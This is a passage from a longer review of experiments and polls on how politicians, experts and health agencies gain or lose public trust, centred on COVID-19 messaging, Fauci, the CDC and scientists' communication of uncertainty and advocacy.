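*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) compared politicians with experts, using an August 2020 survey of 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read one of two plans for managing the pandemic. One put public health first, with severe restrictions and an 18-month lockdown. The other put economic recovery first, with fewer restrictions and a 6-month lockdown.

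Flores and colleagues randomly attributed the plan to leading politicians of the left, leading politicians of the right, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization. In the American version, the politicians included Joe Biden and Donald Trump, according to a University of Colorado Boulder summary.

Participants rated their support on a scale from −3 to +3. Average support was 0.66 when the plan came from the other side's politicians, 0.93 when it came from a coalition, 0.99 when it came from experts and 1.00 when it came from their own side's politicians. The experts therefore did no better than people's own politicians, but they had the advantage of not putting off half the audience.

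How much a politician lowers support therefore depends on who is listening. If half the audience supports the minister and half opposes them, average support by these figures would be 0.83 for the minister's plan and 0.99 for the same plan from experts. If nine in ten listeners are supporters, the minister's average rises to about 0.97, almost the same as the experts'.

Every version of the plan had a proposer, so it is unclear whether people rated the plan higher when their own side proposed it or lower when the other side did. The proposer's side also had only a small effect. Support differed by 0.34 points between the two sides' politicians, less than half the 0.77-point difference between the public health plan and the economic one.

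The proposer divided people most in Sweden and Italy. The United States was not significantly more divided than the average, despite its reputation, and Flores and colleagues found no polarising effect in the United Kingdom. Yet when participants rated how much they liked and trusted politicians on each side, before seeing the plan, the gap in Britain was almost as wide as the average across the seven countries. One possible explanation for the lack of polarisation over the plan is that the Labour opposition had broadly supported the Conservative government's restrictions, so voters who disliked the other party had no particular reason to dislike its plan.

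Participants in the experiment were judging a policy decision rather than an estimate of risk. Virologists know more than politicians about how a disease spreads, but they have no special standing to decide whether 18 months of lockdown is justified. The experiment shows that people will accept such a plan from experts, but not that they would believe an expert's estimate of the danger more readily than a minister's.

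### Advice that did better without a president's name

*The effect of spokesperson attribution on public health message sharing* (Abu-Akel, Spitz and West, 2021) describes another experiment, which did include a version with no speaker. The researchers recruited 12,194 people in Brazil, Italy, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland and the United States in the last week of March 2020, mostly through Facebook advertisements. Everyone read the same advice about social distancing, and most also saw a photograph of a public figure and a line saying that this person supported the advice.

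The public figure was the actor Tom Hanks, the media personality Kim Kardashian, a senior politician from the participant's own country, or Anthony Fauci, the immunologist who led the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to share the message on social media.

Compared with naming no speaker, naming Fauci raised the average by 0.28 points, though it made no significant difference among participants aged 33 or over. Naming the politician lowered the average by 0.23, Hanks by 0.39 and Kardashian by 1.57. These three names may have lowered it because most people already accepted the advice and the name only gave them a reason to hesitate.

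However, willingness to share a message is a poor measure of belief in it. Some people may have agreed with the advice but not wanted friends to see them sharing an endorsement from Donald Trump or Kim Kardashian. Abu-Akel and colleagues also tested only one expert, who was famous, and they say they cannot tell whether people responded to his expertise, his age or his appearances on television.

The politician did best in Brazil. The researchers found no evidence that President Jair Bolsonaro supported social distancing, so they used his health minister, Luiz Henrique Mandetta, who had opposed his own government's position. His opposition may have made him more believable, like the mayoral candidate who told listeners what they did not expect to hear. Fauci did better than the politician in Spain, South Korea and the United States, and about as well in Italy and Switzerland.

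### Politicians among their own supporters

By the spring of 2021, Americans could get vaccinated against COVID-19, and many of those who refused were Republicans. Focus groups had suggested that the best way to persuade them was to avoid politics and have a public health expert present the facts. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) tested this advice on 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Some watched a short clip of an expert giving facts, and others watched Trump endorsing the vaccine.

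Compared with a control group, people who watched Trump were 85% more likely to say "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. The expert made no significant difference. But the sample was small, and Robertson and colleagues estimate that the expert's effect was between making a "yes" 39% less likely and making it slightly more than twice as likely. That range includes 85%, so the expert might have been as persuasive as Trump. Trump also made political claims in his clip and the expert did not, so the speaker may not explain the whole result.

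In a March 2021 experiment, *Test of vaccine endorsement by political in versus out group sources* compared endorsements by Trump and Barack Obama. Participants said they were more likely to get vaccinated if the former president from their own party had endorsed the vaccine. Trump's endorsement accounted for this result, raising stated intentions among Republicans and lowering them among Democrats. The researchers thought that people's liking for Trump and their suspicion that he was biased might explain the difference.

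Politicians may be able to persuade their supporters that a vaccine is unsafe as well as that it is safe, so supporters' trust in a claim doesn't show that it is true. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes an experiment, run after the 2016 election, that showed 316 people either Trump's tweets against vaccines or his tweets about golf. The tweets against vaccines made his supporters more hesitant about vaccination.

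Trump did not sway his supporters in every study. *Assessing the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine lotteries* cites earlier work in which neither Trump's endorsement nor the World Health Organization's changed Republicans' intentions. His effect may have depended on the timing, what he said, or how many of the people who would listen to him had already made up their minds.

### Did anyone get vaccinated?

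All these results are about what people said they would support, share or do. To test actual behaviour, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, made a 27-second advertisement from clips of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. In October 2021 they spent almost $100,000 showing it on YouTube. They randomly chose which counties would see it from a set that leaned towards Trump and had low vaccination rates, then compared official vaccination counts.

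Trump and Fox News had both questioned how serious the pandemic was, so Larsen and colleagues expected their support for the vaccine to be especially persuasive. Trump was also speaking mostly to his own side, because YouTube placed the advertisement more often on the Fox News channel than on any other. The timing also helped, because 91% of Democrats had already had the vaccine by then, compared with 62% of Republicans, so there were few Democrats left for him to discourage.

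The advertisement led to about 103 more vaccinations in the average county where it was shown. That is about 104,000 across 1,014 counties, at roughly a dollar each. If all the additional people vaccinated went on to complete the course, the campaign might have prevented 839 deaths.

The evidence for any effect is fairly weak. The probability of seeing an increase at least this large by chance was 0.097, while researchers usually want less than 0.05. That figure comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only for an increase. A test that also allowed for Trump putting people off would give about 0.19. When Larsen and colleagues gave more weight to counties with more people, the result was no longer significant even at the 0.10 level.

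A small effect would be very hard to detect in county totals, but the campaign was so cheap that even a small effect would have been worthwhile. If the true increase was near the lower end of the 90% range, each extra vaccination cost about $59, which is less than the estimated cost under some state lotteries. A health department that could run such an advertisement for $100,000 would probably be right to try it. But there was no similar advertisement with a doctor in it, so the trial can't show that a politician was the better choice.

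The advertisement seemed to work better in counties where Trump had won less than 69.4% of the vote, the median for the sample. This does not fit the idea that the most loyal supporters are the easiest to persuade. In the most loyal counties, those still unvaccinated in October 2021 may have been people nobody could persuade.

### Briefings in London and Washington

In the experiments, people saw one name beside one message, but during the pandemic they saw politicians and scientists together, often for months. At the British government's televised briefings, a minister usually appeared with advisers such as Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, and Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser. In Washington, Trump led many of the briefings in the spring of 2020, and Fauci often stood near him.

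The British speakers mostly appeared to agree. This made the advice easier to follow, but it also made it hard to tell the scientists' judgement of the risk from the ministers' policy decision, especially when ministers said they were following the science. An adviser who stands beside a minister announcing a lockdown seems to support its length and exemptions, even if nobody asked him about them. In the BSE crisis, scientists shared the blame when the policy went wrong.

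American viewers could often see that the president and the scientists disagreed. *Social media and public perception as core aspect of public health* describes Trump's public statements about masks in 2020 as largely negative, although the CDC and his coronavirus task force recommended wearing them. He posted one clearly positive message on 20 July, with a picture of himself in a mask, but soon went back to criticising masks.

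Fauci's presence did not always help President Trump. *A Rapid Qualitative Assessment of the Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports interviews with gay and bisexual men living with HIV in the American South. One 23-year-old said he did not trust what Trump said, especially because people like Fauci would immediately say "that's actually not the case". A few interviews cannot represent the country, but this man's reasoning was sound. Listeners have more reason to doubt a politician when the expert he brings contradicts him than when he appears alone.

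There is also little sign in the polls that Fauci made Trump more credible. In July 2020, after months of joint appearances, YouGov (2020) found that 73% of Republicans trusted Trump's medical advice but only 6% of Democrats did, even though Democrats admired Fauci. The split was nearly the reverse for Biden, who had no immunologist beside him and was trusted by 68% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans.

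Party labels made no difference to support for the plans in Britain that August, but this does not show that the British arrangement was better. The experiment did not test the briefings, and Labour's support for restrictions may matter more than who spoke at them. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry later found that rule-breaking by ministers and their advisers had undermined public confidence, damage that no choice of speaker could have prevented.

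### How Fauci lost the Republicans

Fauci began the pandemic with support from both parties. *The Relation between Media Consumption and Misinformation* reports that on 11 March 2020 he told Fox News viewers the coronavirus was ten times more lethal than seasonal flu, and that the conservative host Sean Hannity repeatedly vouched for his credibility. In April about 8 in 10 Americans trusted him to provide reliable information, and the shares were similar among Republicans and Democrats. Within two years only about 5 in 10 Americans trusted him, and only a quarter of Republicans. These figures come from KFF, a health research organisation, in a *Washington Post* report quoted by Political Wire (2026).

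The partisan split in trust in Fauci seems to have started early. During the 2020 election campaign, 69% of Biden's supporters told YouGov that they trusted Fauci a lot, compared with 11% of Trump's. By June 2021 he was chief medical adviser to Biden's White House. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the overall share of people confident that he was giving trustworthy advice about COVID-19 fell from 71% in April 2021 to 65% in January 2022. Medical Xpress (2022) gives the results by party. The Washington Times (2022) reports an NBC News poll about the CDC and Biden, also from January 2022.

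| Poll | Speaker | Democrats who trust them | Republicans who trust them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, April 2021 | Fauci | 92% | 47% |
| Annenberg, January 2022 | Fauci | 88% | 36% |
| Annenberg, January 2022 | CDC | 89% | 50% |
| NBC, January 2022 | CDC | 69% | 22% |
| NBC, January 2022 | Biden | 73% | 8% |

In the same month, half of Republicans had confidence in the CDC according to Annenberg, but fewer than a quarter trusted it according to NBC. The wording of the questions may explain much of this gap, so comparing answers within one poll is safer than comparing them across polls. Even so, if about 8 in 10 Republicans trusted Fauci in April 2020 and 47% had confidence in him a year later, he probably lost the trust of more Republicans in that first year than in the nine months that followed.

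Standing beside politicians may not fully explain why Fauci lost them. He did become associated with both presidents, first as a scientist who contradicted the Republican one and then as an adviser to the Democratic one. But he also spoke in favour of lockdowns, masks and vaccines, and Reuters' *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment at Rand Paul-led US Senate COVID hearing* (2026) describes him as the main target of conservatives' anger about such measures. Many people who had lost a business or seen their children's school close would have resented him even if he had never entered the White House.

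Polls on other speakers suggest that Fauci's own appearances only partly explain why Republicans lost trust in him. *The COVID-19 Pandemic* (Kirzinger, Presiado and colleagues, 2023) reports that trust in the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, also fell mostly among Republicans. Neither agency had a spokesman nearly as famous as Fauci. People still trusted those they knew. In 2022, KFF found that they trusted their own doctors and employers more than the CDC, the FDA or their state governments for information about COVID-19 vaccines.

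Distrust of Fauci did not always stop people from getting vaccinated. Larsen and colleagues cite polls in which 62% of Republicans had had the vaccine by October 2021, but only 36% had confidence in Fauci three months later. If both polls are roughly right, at least a quarter of Republicans got vaccinated without confidence in the country's best-known advocate of vaccination. They may have listened to a family doctor, needed the vaccine for work, or been afraid of the disease.

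Behaviour still differed greatly by party. Democrats were consistently more likely than Republicans to tell KFF that they wore masks, kept their distance and got vaccinated, although people with weak immune systems in both parties were among those most likely to take precautions. By the early autumn of 2021, death rates from COVID-19 were nearly three times as high in counties that had voted heavily for Trump as in those that had voted heavily for Biden. These counties also differed in age, income and education, so the gap does not show that distrust of scientists caused the deaths. There is also little research linking polarisation to health behaviour. A systematic review, *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, included only nine studies, all from the United States or Europe.

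The dispute about Fauci continued after he retired in 2022. In January 2025 Biden pardoned him in advance to protect him from politically motivated prosecution. On 29 July 2026 he appeared before a Senate committee whose Republican chairman, Rand Paul, had repeatedly said Fauci should end up "behind bars". Popli (2026), in *Fauci Pleads the Fifth at Senate Hearing on COVID*, reports that Fauci used his constitutional right not to incriminate himself and refused to answer questions. Reuters counted more than 100 unanswered questions, including one about the colour of his tie. The committee scheduled a vote on holding him in contempt.

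A scientist who watched that hearing might reasonably decide never to become the public face of a government's response. The people who take the job instead may be those who care least about their reputations, or who already have a political party's protection. Ford's aides worried about how the swine flu programme would affect the president, but they had no reason to fear that senators would try to jail Salk.

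### Trust in the CDC changes sides

KFF polls showed trust in the CDC falling between 2020 and 2022, especially among Republicans. By April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, trust in the CDC and the FDA had risen among Republicans and fallen among Democrats. KFF suggested that this might reflect divided opinions about the administration's efforts to overhaul the agencies and change vaccine policy.

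Few people outside the CDC could have judged whether its science had got better or worse in three months, but they knew that a different president was in charge of it. Flores and colleagues had found a similar pattern with lockdown plans, which people liked less when the other side's politicians proposed them. The CDC was supposed to be the kind of nonpartisan expert that the study compared with politicians, but by 2025 many Americans seem to have treated it as part of the administration in power.

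The larger changes came after the April poll, so it does not measure their effect on trust. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and appointed new ones. In August the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. She told senators that Kennedy had wanted her to approve the new committee's recommendations in advance, which he denied.

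If Democrats' trust in the CDC fell further, they would not necessarily be mistaken. When a health secretary can replace all the advisers at once, the advisers' recommendation is weaker evidence that a vaccine policy is sound, because the secretary may have chosen people who already agreed with him. The same problem arises when an agency may be under orders, and it would arise just as much if a Democratic secretary replaced the advisers. Republicans who thought Biden's White House was telling the CDC what to say were reasoning the same way, whether or not they were right about the facts.

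A president who takes firmer control of a health agency may therefore raise trust in it among his own voters, but he risks lowering trust among everyone else. The next president may reverse this effect without restoring the trust the agency had before. If trust keeps shifting with each change of president, the CDC's next warning about a new virus will persuade mainly the sitting president's voters, however good its evidence is.

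## Do scientists lose trust by admitting doubt, being wrong or taking sides?

Surveys show that the public has not turned against scientists in general, even though Fauci lost support among Republicans. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall.

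People rated scientists higher for competence (4.02) than for integrity (3.58), benevolence (3.55) or openness (3.33). Some 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought most scientists were honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. Most of those who didn't say scientists were honest chose the middle of the scale, so more people were unsure about scientists' honesty than denied it.

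Eighty-three per cent of respondents agreed that scientists should communicate about science with the public. But 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies and roughly another quarter were neutral, leaving about half in favour. Conservatives and people on the right were less keen on scientists taking part in policymaking.

German surveys found a similar mixture of views. According to *An anchor in troubled times*, 81% of respondents in April 2020 agreed that political decisions about the coronavirus should be based on science, compared with 56% for decisions about climate change in September 2019. But during the pandemic more people also thought it was not up to scientists to get involved in politics. Someone can hold both views if they want a minister to use a virologist's judgement of the risk but don't want the virologist to make the policy decision.

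American experience is a poor guide to the rest of the world. In 48 of the 68 countries, Cologna and colleagues found no credible evidence that liberals and conservatives differed in their trust in scientists. They suggest that what political leaders say about scientists may matter more than voters' own ideology. But they asked about scientists in general, and people may feel differently about a particular field such as AI. A one-time survey also cannot show what makes trust rise or fall, so researchers have used experiments to test how trust changes when scientists admit doubt, make mistakes or take sides.

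### A range or a vague caveat

Officials often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this concern. In the first, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others were also given a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or told that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Other versions used the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature.

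The researchers then pooled the results of all four experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

| What readers saw | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range as well as the estimate | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement that the estimate was uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A fall of 0.55 would move a typical reader from the middle of the group to about the 29th percentile, while a fall of 0.03 would hardly move them at all. The range therefore barely reduced trust in the source. The vague statement reduced it slightly, although three of the four experiments found no significant effect when analysed individually.

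It is reasonable to trust a number less on learning that it is uncertain. The vague statement made the unemployment figure seem about twice as uncertain as the range did, perhaps because readers had to imagine how far off it might be. Halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the figure seemed, probably because few people know how accurate an unemployment figure ought to be.

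Adding only the word "estimated" did not make readers notice any uncertainty. In one experiment, printing a range beside the central estimate did not significantly lower trust in the number, but printing the same range alone did.

Giving a range did little harm to trust, even on a divisive subject. In the fourth experiment, which used migration statistics, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less whichever version they read, but they reacted to the uncertainty no differently from other people. The researchers also tested a real BBC News article in October 2019. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others that it was between 3.7% and 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, trust in the figure and in the statisticians was about the same for both versions.

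Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found similar results with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source. In a further study, saying only that the number was uncertain could lower both.

These experiments were mostly about findings, such as how many people were out of work last summer. A judgement about the risk from next winter's influenza is harder to express as a range, because nobody can check it by counting more carefully. Advisers can still give a range, though. In 1976, for example, Ford could have received the vaccine advisers' private range of 2% to 20% instead of the phrase "strong possibility".

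### How far to believe the reassuring average

The broadest review of this research suggests that admitting doubt carries little risk of losing trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies had individually found no significant effect.

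According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data*, 27 of the 28 experiments used fictitious texts, and 15 did not name a specific author, so participants had little existing trust to lose. A well-known official who admits doubt might lose more trust than an anonymous report if opponents quote her hesitations, or less if people already think she is honest. Only seven of the studies were free of major design flaws, but those seven gave the same result.

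An average of zero can also hide opposite reactions. An earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes studies of people reading about environmental health risks, in which 25% to 49% took a range as a sign that the government was honest or competent, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. If the second group consists mainly of people who already distrust the government, giving a range may be least effective with the people officials most want to reach.

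Uncertainty about a number also differs from doubt about the quality of the evidence. In three experiments with 6,489 people, *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* found that readers reacted more strongly when told that evidence was poor than when told that it was good. A scientist who says a vaccine is between 70% and 90% effective may lose very little trust. If she adds that the figure comes from one small, badly run trial, people may justifiably trust the figure much less.

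### Telling people about the drawbacks

Officials may worry less about their reputations than about whether people will follow their advice. In 1976 the CDC kept quiet about coincidental deaths because it feared discouraging vaccination. The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and his colleagues tested the effects of candour about vaccines in experiments published in 2021, with more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the United States. Participants read a vague, reassuring description of a COVID-19 vaccine or a specific one that disclosed either good or bad features.

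When the specific description was unfavourable, fewer people wanted the vaccine, but trust in the health authorities was higher. The vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and made conspiracy theories more appealing. Candour about a poor vaccine therefore lowers uptake, and a health department should not expect careful wording to prevent this. But low uptake of a vaccine with serious drawbacks may simply mean that people understood what they were told.

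Surveys of people who had doubts about vaccination also suggest that vagueness does harm. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 265 of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines generally. Of those 265, about 91% blamed messages they could not understand, and 61% felt important information was missing. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because people often can't tell what changed their minds, and it is easier to say that information was hidden than to admit to having been frightened.

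### When experts disagree

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that conflict between experts lowers a source's credibility more than uncertainty the experts agree on. For example, suppose two volcanologists in one valley both say that the chance of an eruption this year is between 5% and 25%, while in the next valley one says 5% and the other says 25%. People in both valleys have received much the same information about the danger, but those in the second may conclude that one of the experts is incompetent, and they have to decide which.

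A later meta-analysis, Guo, Liu and Chen's *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (2025), found milder effects across 43 articles covering nearly 63,000 participants. Disagreement did not significantly change how credible people found a message or its source, but it made their attitudes to the subject slightly less favourable, by 0.12 standard deviations. Error ranges and similar technical uncertainty had about the same effect on attitudes (−0.15) and did not reduce credibility either.

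General admissions that science does not yet know something slightly increased credibility, by 0.09. This seems to conflict with the finding that vague caveats damaged trust in unemployment figures, but Guo and colleagues left out economic topics and considered a different kind of statement. "It remains to be seen whether this drug works" describes a gap in knowledge, whereas "this figure could be higher or lower" casts doubt on something the speaker has just said.

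The effect of disagreement also depends on the subject. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding a phrase such as "although some scientists disagree" to a message had a negative effect when the message was about climate change but not when it was about genetically modified organisms. In other studies, reading opposing scientific views made people think better of a message. The results are mixed, so a dispute between experts could still do harm in a particular case even if the average effect on credibility is zero.

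None of this shows that experts should hide their disagreements. The experiments compare people who hear about a dispute with people who never do, but in practice the public may well find out, as CBS viewers did on the evening Ford announced the swine flu programme. Often the realistic choice is whether people hear about a disagreement from the experts themselves or from a reporter.

### When the evidence changes

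If officials admit doubt at the start, people may feel less betrayed when a reassurance fails, as it did over British beef. Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 in *When evidence changes*, using 800 people and an invented vaccine. Participants read a public health authority's announcement that the vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. The announcement presented this as fact to some and as uncertain to others.

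Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) describes several versions of the uncertain statement. One gave no reason for the uncertainty, another said that few people had received the vaccine so far, and a third said that it was difficult to track what happened to patients. All the participants then read new evidence that the authority had been wrong. Those who had been told of the uncertainty lost less trust in the authority, and giving reasons for the uncertainty did not seem to do harm.

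In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Eleonore Batteux and her colleagues report a similar experiment, in which a vaccine turned out to be less effective than a government representative had said. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had first heard a message that admitted uncertainty.

It is sensible for listeners to behave like this. Suppose a reliable agency is right exactly as often as it claims to be, while an unreliable one is right half the time, whatever it claims. A listener who initially thinks an agency is equally likely to be either should revise that opinion as follows.

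| How sure the agency said it was | Chance that it is reliable if it proves right | Chance that it is reliable if it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 66% | 2% |
| 80% | 62% | 29% |

An agency that claims near-certainty gains four extra percentage points if it is right and loses 27 if it is wrong. An official who is 99% sure should say so, because she will rarely be wrong. An official who is 80% sure but claims 99% will be proved wrong one time in five. She may still be tempted to exaggerate if nobody will discover the truth until she has left office, which could easily happen with a disease that takes decades to appear.

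The experiments probably overstate how much protection a caveat gives in real life. Participants read the correction soon after the original statement, when they could still remember the caveat. Real corrections may come months or years later, and van der Bles and colleagues note that journalists regularly leave uncertainty out of their reports. Someone who saw only the headline never saw the caveat. People are more likely to remember an agency's doubts if it repeats them in every announcement and says what evidence would change its mind.

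### Crying wolf about tornadoes

Tornado warnings are a good place to study one kind of error, the false alarm, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States turn out to be false.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths, after allowing for the strength of each tornado and other differences between places. Simmons and Sutter did not observe what residents did when they heard the warning, so they could not confirm the obvious explanation, that people had stopped taking shelter.

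In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported different results from four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. Residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to say they sheltered.

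These results are hard to reconcile. Deaths are a better measure than what people say they do, but places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the economists could not measure. The safest conclusion is that frequent false alarms may make people respond less, but that the effect isn't large or consistent enough to appear in every study.

The tornado research is even less informative about a danger that arises once. A resident of Alabama may hear several tornado warnings in a year, and obeying one may mean spending half an hour in the basement. Tens of millions of Americans had an injection because of the single swine flu warning of 1976, and a few of them were paralysed. People may resent a false alarm more for what it led them to do than for the mistaken forecast. If so, a burdensome or harmful precaution would damage trust even after one warning.

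One false alarm is also very weak evidence about the speaker. In the earlier invented example, 70% of the competent agency's warnings were false alarms, compared with 93% of those from the seller of protective equipment, so a warning from the seller was only about 1.3 times as likely to be false. A listener would need many warnings to tell the two apart by their records, and with pandemics or new technologies there may never be enough. She would learn more by asking what the agency knew when it gave the warning and how sure it claimed to be.

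A warning can also look false because it worked. If officials close a contaminated well and nobody falls ill, a resident may conclude that the water was harmless. Tornado forecasters rarely have this problem, because taking shelter does not stop the tornado.

### Scientists who recommend a policy

Many scientists believe they will lose credibility if they tell the public what to do. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* describes a test of this belief from the summer of 2014. John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University showed over 1,200 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts.

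In some versions of the post, Wilson discussed policy options or urged people to act on climate change without saying how. In others he recommended a specific policy, either limiting carbon emissions from coal-fired power stations or building more nuclear ones. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that people viewed him with more suspicion only when he called for nuclear power. Even then, his credibility fell only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

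Nuclear power was a surprising exception, because audiences sometimes find a speaker more persuasive when he says something they did not expect, and many people would expect a climate scientist to prefer wind farms. Wilson also doesn't seem to have advocated more strongly in the nuclear post than in the coal one, since each recommended a single policy. Perhaps people disliked the idea of more nuclear power stations and thought less of Wilson for proposing them.

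The experiment is good evidence that one mild post does little harm, but weaker evidence about a scientist who campaigns for years. Wilson had no record, opponents or television appearances, and participants had no reason to connect him with a political party.

### A journal endorses a candidate

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, criticising Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) examines how learning about the endorsement affected people's opinion of the journal. In the summer of 2021, half of a sample of 4,260 Americans saw a summary of the endorsement, while the others read about the journal's new visual design.

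Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. A fall of 0.85 would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 20th percentile. Among Biden supporters, trust in the journal's knowledge rose by only 0.11, and trust in its impartiality did not rise. The gap between the two groups' trust in its knowledge more than tripled.

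The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles about new COVID-19 variants and vaccines, from *Nature* and other sources. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for the *Nature* articles, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The Delta variant was spreading quickly at the time, so some people seem to have given up useful information about their own health because they distrusted its publisher.

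Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally, including those who had nothing to do with *Nature*'s decision, also fell, but by much less (0.13 for their knowledge and 0.16 for their impartiality). Trump supporters' belief in human-caused climate change did not change significantly, nor did their belief that climate scientists agree about it.

Reading *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden did not significantly change people's opinions of how well he or Trump would handle the pandemic or use scientific advice.

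Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were sure that one had happened. This suggests that they were learning something about the journal, rather than just reacting to an unwelcome reminder of politics. It makes sense to think *Nature* less impartial after learning that it has backed a candidate, but Trump supporters lowered their opinion of its knowledge of vaccines even more, which makes less sense.

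The experiment shows how people react when told about an endorsement. It doesn't show how much harm the real one did, because many voters never heard of it. Zhang also measured reactions only once, so nobody knows how long they lasted.

He reconciles his results with Kotcher's by placing advocacy on a scale, an idea he takes from the climate scientist Simon Donner. Reporting a finding is lower on the scale than recommending a policy, and telling people how to vote is near the top, where the risk to credibility is greatest. This fits the large difference between the two experiments but not the difference between coal and nuclear power. Credibility may depend just as much on whether a statement puts the scientist on the opposite side from the listener, as endorsing Biden did with every Trump supporter.

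### Advocates and honest brokers

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. proposed a way for scientists to take part in policy without taking sides. He distinguishes an "issue advocate", who tries to narrow the choice to a preferred policy, from an "honest broker of policy alternatives", who sets out the full range of options and leaves the choice to others. In the invented case of the contaminated well, an advocate would tell the mayor to close it, while an honest broker would explain the cost of closing the well, filtering the water or leaving it alone, and how many cancer cases to expect from each.

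Pielke accepts that advocacy is proper in a democracy. He objects most strongly to disguised advocacy, when scientists claim that the evidence alone requires the policy they want. Sencer's swine flu memo is a good example. An honest broker would have included the option of storing the vaccine, and Ford might still have decided to vaccinate.

Being an honest broker is difficult for one person. A virologist may know a lot about vaccines but very little about how school closures affect children, so Pielke thinks the role often suits a committee with varied expertise. Choosing which options to list also requires value judgements. Including "do nothing" makes it look more respectable, but a broker who leaves it out has started to advocate.

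The strongest objection is that staying neutral also has consequences, as it may have had in L'Aquila, where the scientists left a false reassurance uncorrected. A similar argument about climate change, made on a Massey University blog, is that when scientists avoid advocacy, interest groups take their place and may promote policies with no scientific support. After Zhang's study appeared, *Nature*'s editors defended political endorsements on related grounds, arguing that the scientific community has to speak out when a candidate threatens science.

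This objection works better for some kinds of speech than for others. The scientists in L'Aquila could have corrected a false statement about earthquakes without recommending anything, and Kotcher's results suggest that they could even have advised people to sleep outdoors without losing much credibility. *Nature* could have listed the Trump administration's errors without telling readers how to vote. Zhang notes that nobody has tested whether criticism alone would have done the same damage. The harm of staying silent is a weak reason to speak out if doing so changes no minds, and the endorsement apparently changed none.

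The experiments don't show how much trust scientists lose by staying silent. Wilson posted something in every version, and even the participants who did not see the endorsement read a message from *Nature*. People may be least forgiving of a scientist who knew about a danger and kept quiet until it was too late, but no experiment compared Wilson or *Nature* with one.

### How large the effects are

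| What the scientist or agency does | Effect on trust | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a numerical range | Almost none for the source (−0.03) and a small loss for the number (−0.15) | Firm for statistics, but hardly tested with well-known speakers |
| Says only that a figure is uncertain | Small loss for the source (−0.21) and a larger one for the number (−0.55) | Firm for the number, but three of four experiments found no significant loss for the source |
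| Discloses a vaccine's drawbacks | Trust rises but fewer people want the vaccine | Large experiments in two countries |
| Disagrees openly with other experts | No average loss of credibility, slightly less favourable attitudes (−0.12) | Many studies with mixed results |
| Turns out to be wrong | Trust falls, but less if the speaker admitted doubt beforehand | Consistent, but from invented vaccines and quick corrections |
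| Raises repeated false alarms | Unclear | Studies of tornado warnings conflict |
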